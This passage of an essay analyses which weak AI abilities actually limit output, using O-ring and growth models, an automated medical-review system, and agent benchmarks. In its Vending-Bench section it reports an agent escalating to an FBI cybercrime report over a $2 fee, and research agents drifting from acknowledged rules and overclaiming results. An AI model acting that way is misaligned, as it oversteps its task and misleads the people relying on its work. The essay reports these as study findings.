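The bad step matters so much mainly because it has more room to improve. Improving it by one percentage point raises output by 0.91 of a point, about twice the 0.46 gained from improving a good step by the same amount. The larger difference is that the bad step can improve by 50 points and each good step by only one.

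A poor result doesn't prove that a job has one bad step. Ten steps with a quality of 0.925 each also give an output of 0.46, and perfecting any one of them would raise it only to 0.50.

The model also assumes that nobody can catch a bad step and repeat it. That was true for the shuttle's crew, but an office worker who spots a bad paragraph can ask for another. In the invented job, retrying the tenth step once whenever it fails would raise that step's quality from 0.5 to 0.75 and the job's output to 0.69. Demirer and colleagues multiply chances of success in the same way, but in their chains a failure leads to another attempt rather than the loss of the whole product.

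### What happens to the worker's time

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the rest and do them better.

Suppose an engineer works six hours a day on a product that requires three tasks. She needs four hours to do any of them perfectly, and with less time the quality falls in proportion. A machine can do each task with a quality of 0.5:

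| Who does the work | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, two hours per task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Machine does task 1, engineer spends three hours on each of the others | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Machine does everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The machine is no better at task 1 than the engineer was, and it is now the weakest part of the process. Output still more than doubles, because she has more time for the other two tasks.

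This can also raise her pay. If a day's output is worth $800 at full quality, its value rises from $100 to $225. After paying $50 to rent the machine, the employer has $175 left, and competition for engineers could push her pay above $100. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the machine makes the worker's remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

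They also find that automating one task changes the benefit of automating another, and that a firm may have to automate several at once. For example, a nurse might spend an hour a day on each of two forms, and a home visit might take two hours. A machine that fills in one form saves her an hour, which isn't enough for another visit. If each machine costs $30 a day and a visit is worth $80, her employer loses $30 a day by buying one machine but gains $20 a day by buying both.

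Common estimates of how many jobs AI threatens add up the risk to each task. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks depend on one another, this method overstates how many workers AI will displace.

The result reverses if a machine can do the whole job. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that demand for human work rises when machines take over some steps of a complex task and falls when they take over all of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares radiologists with Uber drivers. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, while a self-driving car could do everything an Uber driver is paid for. Radiologists' pay could also have risen for other reasons, such as greater demand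 for scans.

### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They model output as a combination of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. Total output then stays finite even if some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts, because the economy still needs the others.

In the slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones estimates that unlimited software would make Americans only 2% richer. To see where this figure comes from, let S be the output of the tasks that software does, N the output of everything else, and a and b their weights. Total output Y follows from the generalized mean:

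Yᵖ = a × Sᵖ + b × Nᵖ, with p = 1 − 1/σ

Because σ is below 1, p is negative. In a competitive economy, the share of income that goes to software is its share of the sum:

s = a × Sᵖ / Yᵖ

The share that goes to everything else is therefore 1 − s = b × Nᵖ / Yᵖ. Now let S grow without limit. Since p is negative, Sᵖ shrinks to zero and only b × Nᵖ remains, which equals (1 − s) × Yᵖ. The ratio of new output Y′ to old output is

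Y′ / Y = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software's share is about 2%. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ratio is 1 / 0.98, a gain of 2%. The next table applies the formula to other values of σ, and to a case where machines become infinitely productive at all mental work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy:

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited mental work |
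|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of σ, which implies a gain of 0.9% rather than 2%. For mental work at that value, they print 18% rather than 19%. Both gains become infinite as σ approaches 1.

The estimate covers only the tasks that software does now. If better software also took over bookkeeping or driving, it would affect far more than 2% of the economy. The formula also assumes that what people pay for software reflects how much a little more of it would add.

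It also holds everything else fixed. If the people and equipment that now produce software moved to other work and were equally productive there, the output of everything else would also rise by about 2%, and the total gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4%. Any effect of better software on scientific research would add to that.

### The evidence for weak links

Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on studies of how easily machines can replace workers, which almost always find an elasticity below 1. One review puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these figures, because firms can also respond to prices by moving a task from workers to machines, which makes substitution look easier.

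Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers in American private business. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share should have grown as computing became cheap and plentiful. It rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

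There is some historical evidence for this too. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped moving tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth in private business since then would not have happened, even if the machines already in use had kept improving. Improving machines that do the same tasks soon adds little, because the tasks people still do limit total output.

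This estimate depends heavily on how quickly firms automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature which tasks firms had automated in each decade. From its answers, they calculate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms automated tasks at half the rate those answers imply, the minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They also simulate two futures. If AI continues past patterns of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

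Even a few such tasks have a large effect. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and can never do the remaining 5%. Output then rises by a factor of

20^(σ / (1 − σ))

which is about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. That would be an enormous improvement in living standards, but it is very far from infinite.

### Objections to the growth forecasts

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model leaves out much of what is new about AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks, but in practice companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. It also can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular.

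Companies would probably direct their research at bottlenecks, but that doesn't guarantee quick success. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. The potential rewards were obvious throughout that time.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a new kind of labour that grows much faster than the human population. This may change the forecast less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task the machines do cheaply enough. The forecast depends on how soon machines can do the last human tasks, whether or not the model counts them as workers.

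Another of Coey's objections, which is harder to answer, is that the model gives each task to either a person or a machine, although people often do a task together with AI. A kindergarten teacher with good software might look after more children than she could alone, so AI could strengthen a weak link without replacing her. An economist could divide her job into smaller tasks in the model and give only the paperwork to the machine, but then the result would depend on how finely he divides the job. Coey admits that suggesting extensions to the model is much easier than building them.

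The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in Jones's talk. It argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

The model allows for something like this, since growth explodes when machines can do every task. According to the blog, putting its assumptions into the model should produce its forecasts. So its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mainly about when machines will be able to do tasks such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building.

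The blog's evidence for an early date is the rapid rise in AI benchmarks, including METR's time horizons, and it expects this trend to extend to physical work. That is a large step, because METR measures software tasks. The elasticity would still matter if energy became the new weak link, as the blog expects. Energy supplies may grow faster than human productivity, but even unlimited robots would produce nothing without power. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that AI can't create more land, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

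### Twelve medical reviews in two days

One medical project shows how an AI system can be very useful without replacing the people who do the work. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question and combine their results. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) describes otto-SR, a system that decides which studies belong in a review and extracts their data. Cao and colleagues used it to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they say would normally take about 12 work-years.

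The system often did better than people. This table comes from tests on other reviews, against graduate-level researchers:

| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies that it kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies that it rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data that it extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

For the 12 Cochrane reviews, it screened 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the updated data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and another lost its significant result.

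Mollick cites this study in One Useful Thing as an example of a bottleneck. The system can't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data, which human reviewers do routinely. He says this accounts for less than 1% of the errors but still prevents full automation.

People dealt with a few missing files, and in a revised version of the study, two reviewers also checked the system's output before the researchers combined the results. If the two days don't include this checking, the system saved people less time than it first appears.

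Justin Clark of Bond University objected more broadly that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks in a review, according to a news report that the librarian Gary Price excerpted. It didn't design the review, search for studies, judge their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The revised version adds judgements about bias, but *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a process that begins after someone has uploaded the citations.

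If people still had to do 5% of the work, twelve work-years (roughly 24,000 hours) would fall to about 1,200 hours, and the same staff could produce 20 times as many reviews. The process would not be fully automated, but a hospital waiting for up-to-date evidence would still benefit greatly.

The O-ring model leads to the same conclusion. A review might be worthless without the unpublished data, but the publisher can have a person write the emails requesting it. The quality of that step is then no longer zero, and the machine's speed at the other steps becomes valuable. The person may wait weeks for a reply, though, so the review could take much longer than the hours of work involved.

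### How a weak ability becomes a weak task

The weak links in all these models are tasks, but a capability profile lists abilities. A score of zero on an ability causes a zero on a task only if the task requires that ability and nothing substitutes for it.

We can write the connection as an equation. Let V be the value of the work, qⱼ the quality of task j, and sᵢ the score for ability i. The value of a small improvement in the ability is

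∂V/∂sᵢ = Σⱼ (∂V/∂qⱼ) × (∂qⱼ/∂sᵢ)

For each task, the equation multiplies how much the total would rise if the task were done better by how much the ability would improve work on the task. The O-ring model describes the first factor, which depends on the other tasks. The second factor is zero if the task doesn't need the ability, and close to zero if notes are already a good substitute for it.

Suppose an AI system handles insurance claims in ten steps with the qualities from the first example. It scores zero for long-term memory, but it reads each customer's history from a file and gets that step right 99% of the time. It judges damage from photographs correctly only 50% of the time. Perfect memory could raise output only from 0.457 to 0.461, while improving the photograph step to 90% would raise it to 0.82. If the company kept no files and every decision depended on a phone call from last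 month, the memory step would always fail, output would be zero, and the weakest-link inference would be right.

A weak ability can also greatly reduce output without causing any task to fail completely. In a job like the hospital director's assistant, poor memory might affect six steps out of ten. If those six are at 0.8 and the other four at 0.99, output is 0.25. Raising the six to 0.95 would bring it to 0.71. The best argument for treating memory as a bottleneck in jobs that depend on months of unwritten knowledge may be that better memory would improve so many steps at once.

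The Cochrane study shows the opposite mismatch, in which a task fails for some reason other than a weak ability. A language model can easily write an email asking for data, but the system had no way to send one and no access to the files. Capability profiles don't measure either kind of access, so a reader who looked only at the scores would miss the step that still required a person.

### An uneven AI with a human partner

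In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) model AI systems and people as having two kinds of knowledge. The AI has more of one kind than people do and less of the other. Every problem has a level of difficulty in both kinds, and someone working alone solves it only if they know enough of both, so a strength in one can't make up for a weakness in the other.

When a person and an AI system work together, the result depends on how they communicate. If they can exchange only complete solutions, one of them has to be able to solve the whole problem. Otherwise, each can supply the part that the other lacks.

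Take an AI system with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and a person with scores of 0.5 and 0.8. If all levels of difficulty are equally common, they solve these shares of problems:

| | AI alone | Together, with complete solutions only | Together, combining partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 18% | 48% | 72% |
| AI's weak score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 27% | 52% | 72% |
| AI's strong score rises from 0.9 to 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

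When the AI works alone, improving its weak side adds nine points to the share of problems solved and improving its strong side adds two, as weakest-link reasoning predicts. When it can combine its knowledge with the person's, improving its weak side adds nothing, because the person already covers that side, and improving its strong side adds eight points. An analyst who remembers her clients might therefore gain more from an AI that is better at statistics than from one with a slightly better memory.

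Improving the weak side would still save some of her time. When the AI attempts each problem first, it now needs help with 82% of them, and it would need help with 73% after the improvement.

Ide and Talamàs focus mainly on workers' income. In their model, a better AI always raises total output. Improving its strong side also raises labour income whenever people and AI work together. Improving its weak side lowers labour income if people and AI can combine partial solutions, because the AI stops needing help with problems that people could have helped it solve. In the example, the chance that the person can help when the AI needs it falls from 66% to 62%. If people and AI can exchange only complete solutions, improving the weak side can raise or lower labour income, and it raises it if the AI's strong side is far enough ahead of people's.

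The best AI for workers can therefore be very uneven. If partial solutions combine and people are good enough at one kind of knowledge, labour income is highest when the AI is perfect at the other kind and as bad as possible at the first. But if only complete solutions count and people are weak enough at one kind, labour income is highest when the AI is perfect at both.

These are theoretical results for two kinds of knowledge and a population of identical people. Ide and Talamàs say researchers still need to find out which kind of communication is typical of different fields.

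### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes studied how electrical systems developed and noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem. He called such a problem a "reverse salient", as Mollick explains in One Useful Thing. A salient is a part of a front line that has pushed ahead, so a reverse salient is a part that has fallen behind.

Engineers tend to concentrate on a lagging part once they see it holds everything else back. Mollick thinks AI companies do this too, and says models improved rapidly at mathematics after it became an obvious barrier. His main example of a sudden improvement is the image generator that let NotebookLM draw whole slides.

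The O-ring model explains why output can jump. Suppose a job has ten steps, and AI can't do the last one. Over several years, AI improves from 0.8 to 0.99 on each of the other nine, but output stays at zero, so someone who looks only at the finished product sees no progress. Then a developer raises the last step to 0.9, and output rises to 0.82.

The same fix would have achieved much less at the start. With the other nine steps at 0.8, raising the last one to 0.9 would have increased output only to 0.12. Fixing a weak link becomes more valuable as the other steps improve, so better memory could help a future AI system far more than it would have helped GPT-4, even if both score zero on memory.

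A reverse salient (the lagging part that holds back a system) is easier to identify after someone has fixed it. If only one of ten steps fails, the cause may be clear. But if three fail, fixing one still leaves output at zero, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the fixed step didn't matter.

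## Testing which ability is the binding constraint

Developers want to know which weak ability holds an AI system back before they spend years improving one. Hausmann and colleagues explain how governments can look for the constraint that holds back an economy.

### Brazil and El Salvador

Hausmann and colleagues compare Brazil and El Salvador, which both grew slowly around 2000 despite large reforms. Both countries saved little. In the 1990s, savings averaged about 19% of output in Brazil and 16% in El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that a lack of savings was holding back Brazil but not El Salvador, even though El Salvador saved less.

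Their main evidence is the price of borrowing. If savings are scarce, borrowers will pay a lot for them. In October 2001, Brazil had the highest real lending rate of 16 Latin American countries, and El Salvador had the lowest.

They also look at what happened when more money became available. Brazil's economy grew when foreign money was easy to get and slowed when it was not. El Salvador received a large increase in money sent home by emigrants, but domestic savings fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly changed.

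Brazil also borrowed so much abroad to make up for its shortage of money that lenders thought it was close to bankruptcy. El Salvador's banks, by contrast, had more money than local borrowers wanted and were lending it in neighbouring countries.

Economists who use this method also check whether activities that need little of the scarce input do better than those that need a lot. If power cuts are a country's main problem, for example, its hand-weavers should do better than its aluminium smelters.

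The method does not always give a clear answer. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, objects that it seldom yields priorities in practice, because an analyst can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, accept that an analyst can judge a constraint only by comparing it with the others.

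### The same signs in AI agents

Each sign has a counterpart that someone could observe in AI agents:

| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High price | Customers pay much more for an agent with memory than for the same agent without it | The version with memory may have other extra features |
| Large response | The agent completes many more jobs when it has what it lacked | The help may supply more than the missing ability |
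| Costly workarounds | Staff spend hours writing briefs, or the agent spends heavily on rereading files | The workaround may already have solved most of the problem |
| Better results where little is needed | The agent does much better on jobs with no history | Jobs with a history may be harder for other reasons |

The best evidence that an ability is the binding constraint is a large improvement in overall performance when that ability improves, because that is how a binding constraint is defined. Prices are also useful evidence, but only if the seller offers two versions that differ only in memory.

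Workarounds are weak evidence of which ability is the binding constraint. The many tools for saving notes show that forgetting causes problems, but not that it causes bigger problems than misreading documents. If a bookkeeper spends ten minutes a week on notes for her agent and the notes work well, perfect memory would save her only those ten minutes. A serious gap might also have no workaround, so looking for workarounds would miss it.

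Comparisons between different kinds of job also provide weak evidence. Models did worse on the longer tasks in OpenAI's GDPval for reasons other than memory. If those tasks had also involved old clients, a reader could easily have blamed memory. A fairer comparison would use jobs of similar length and difficulty, half from new clients and half from old ones.

### An invented accounting agent

Suppose an AI agent closes the monthly accounts of 100 small businesses. Like GPT-5, it scores 0 for long-term memory storage and 40 for visual processing. The firm that uses it tries two kinds of help. One is a file of notes on each client, such as which card the owner also uses for private purchases. The other is better software for reading scanned receipts. The table shows how many accounts the agent closes correctly:

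| | Ordinary reading | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| No client notes | 40 | 70 |
| Client notes | 55 | 90 |

Adding notes alone produces 15 more correct accounts, while improving reading alone produces 30 more. Reading is therefore the binding constraint of the two, although memory has the lower score.

The two gains also reinforce each other. Notes help the agent close 15 more accounts when it reads badly and 20 more when it reads well, presumably because a note about a card doesn't help if the agent can't read the card number on the receipt. With both kinds of help, the agent closes 90 accounts, compared with 85 if the gains simply added up. Under the O-ring model, each improvement would multiply the success rate, and the agent would close 96.

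The firm might still buy the notes first. If the notes cost $300 a month and better reading costs $900, the notes add 5 correct accounts per $100 and better reading adds about 3.3. Cost also lets the firm compare the two improvements, since there is no natural unit for measuring both a file of notes and a better scanner.

One month of accounts would be too few to establish all of this. If each figure came from a separate random sample of 100 accounts, the margin of error on the reinforcement of 5 would be about 17 accounts either way. The firm would need about 1,200 accounts in each of the four conditions to reduce the margin to 5 per 100. It could use fewer if it ran all four versions of the agent on the same accounts.

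### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether AI agents can run a simple business for months of simulated time. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order products by email, stock a vending machine and set prices. In most runs, the model's context holds only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the agent has a scratchpad and two other stores for notes, with no set size limit.

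Most models had five runs each, and their results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end of a run, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476.

Backlund and Petersson then changed one setting at a time, using a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. Cutting the starting money from $500 to $100 greatly reduced sales, while raising it to $2,500 increased them only slightly. Money was evidently a tight constraint at $100 but not at $500. Removing the daily fee did not increase sales.

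They varied memory in the same way by letting the model see 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history. Agents that could see more did worse. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o mini failed because it could see too little of its past. But a longer history also gives a model more text to sort through, so the experiment changed two things at once. With five runs for each size, chance could also have affected the ranking.

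To check whether the agents failed because their context windows filled up, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which this happened with the average day on which sales stopped:

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
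| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson take this as a sign that memory limits did not cause the failures.

However, the low correlation depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. The higher figure doesn't prove that memory was the cause, because a model that sends more messages a day both fills its window and reaches its 2,000-message limit sooner. But memory remains a possible cause, because seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled and the oldest messages had started to drop out.

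The records of individual runs are better evidence. Typically, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the products had arrived and tried to stock the machine. This failed because the products came later in the day. A person would have waited or checked again. In its shortest run, of about 18 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had collapsed, tried to close it, and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

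The agent in that run remembered the delivery date but drew the wrong conclusion from it and then failed to recover, so better memory would probably not have saved the business. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may fail for different reasons.

### Two rejected research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer agents a much harder task. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

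The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then claimed that no useful signal existed.

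Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and identified five causes of failure:

- poor judgement about what makes research publishable
- a lack of creative responses to problems in the research design
- failure to abandon an approach that was not working
- poor use of time and money
- "instruction drift", in which the agents stopped following rules they had acknowledged earlier

Memory was among the reasons, but only as part of instruction drift. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of their instructions when the harness summarised the session. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. They would still have been rejected had they kept to the limit, because the reviewers' main objections were about the research.

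A software fault provided a rough test of how much losing context affected the agent's work. The fault repeatedly forced the harness to restart the session, and each restart lost some of the context the agent had built up. This happened 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, yet Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers. The run with more restarts scored lower, 1 instead of 2, but with only two runs, on different questions, we can't tell whether the restarts were the cause.

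Each agent spent less than half of its budget, so more money would probably not have helped. The model's reasoning did help. In trial runs with it switched off, the papers were so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the reviewers.

The agents also received plenty of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But the agents lacked the ability to act on the criticism, and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

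Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, where the model read a file of instructions at every turn. This should have helped a good deal if forgotten instructions had been the main problem, but the resulting paper had most of the same faults. Because the model and the harness both changed, the rerun does not isolate the effect of memory. The agent also failed in a different way, by spending its whole budget in just over two days.

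The study covers only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias.

A defender of the weakest-link inference could also argue that the poor judgement was a memory problem. Researchers learn what makes a good paper partly from years of rejections, and each agent began the project with no such experience of its own. An agent that had learned from fifty rejected papers might have chosen better data. The experiment can't test this, because no agent worked on more than one project.

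### Asking the people who use AI

Companies also ask their staff what AI can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, covers an internal survey about use of the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members when it claimed that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to settle the question.

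Such a survey can capture parts of a job that a benchmark leaves out. But 16 people from one company is a small sample, and they could all agree that a model can't replace a junior researcher while each has a different weakness in mind.

Experts can also be wrong about how agents will fail. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering problems expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed every such problem except one fault in the harness. The collaborators were better at predicting shortcuts, which ten of the twelve expected.

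They still disagree about the results. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

To find out which ability is limiting the model, a company could ask each employee to name a recent task that she would give to a new colleague but not to the model, and to say what the model would need to do it. If she says the model doesn't know why the team dropped a method last year, she could write a paragraph explaining that and run the task again with it included. If the model still fails, the missing history was not the only problem.

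### Constraints that bind together

Suppose instead that the accounting agent closes 40 accounts correctly with no help, with notes alone, or with better reading alone, but 90 with both. A firm that tested notes and better reading separately would conclude that neither was worth buying.

Testing every combination is rarely practical, because ten kinds of help can be combined in 1,024 ways. It takes fewer tests to start with all the help in place and remove one kind at a time. In the second version of the example, removing either the notes or the better reading would lower the result by 50 accounts, so the firm would see that it needs both. In the original version, removing the notes would lower it by 20 accounts and removing the better reading would lower it by 35.

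The constraint can also move once someone relaxes it. Hausmann and colleagues cite the Dominican Republic, which grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms and then had a banking crisis in 2002. They think growth itself made the country's weak institutions a more serious constraint. Similarly, once the accounting agent reads well, notes would fix 20 of the 30 accounts it still gets wrong, so memory would probably be the next thing to improve. A firm therefore has to repeat its tests when it changes the model, the harness or the work.

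### Memory or judgement about what to record

Giving an agent a place to keep notes doesn't necessarily give it a useful memory. Santos and Hani describe a similar problem with schools. Average schooling in developing countries rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but many people learned little. In six of ten countries in one study, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. An economist who saw that more schooling had not raised incomes could wrongly conclude that skills did not matter.

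Readers could make the same mistake in interpreting an Epoch AI experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite. Three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, played a complex board game with a scratchpad for recording lessons, and had not improved after 30 games. Perhaps memory wasn't what limited them, or perhaps they wrote down the wrong lessons or failed to apply the right ones.

In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of the business on its scratchpad and never reread them. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped it reason. The person who tried the task used the scratchpad to store suppliers' email addresses and account numbers for the next order.

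An experimenter can separate these explanations by keeping the note store the same and changing who writes the notes. Suppose the accounting agent closes 40 accounts correctly without notes, 43 with notes it wrote itself and 55 with notes written by a bookkeeper. The same store holds both sets of notes, so the difference of 12 accounts between them comes from what the notes contain. SkillsBench found a similar pattern with written procedures, which helped when people had curated them but not when the agents had written their own.

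The experimenter also has to check that the agent reads the notes. If the bookkeeper's notes don't help, the experimenter can put the relevant one into the agent's context window. If accuracy then rises, the agent was failing to find or open the right note. If it doesn't, the agent either can't use the information or doesn't need it for these accounts.

Choosing what to keep is arguably part of having a good memory, and Backlund and Petersson credit people's success at long tasks to their ability to pick out what is important. But the distinction between choosing information and storing it still affects what a developer should build. An agent that writes useless notes won't improve with a larger store, but it might improve if its developer trained it on examples of notes that later proved useful.
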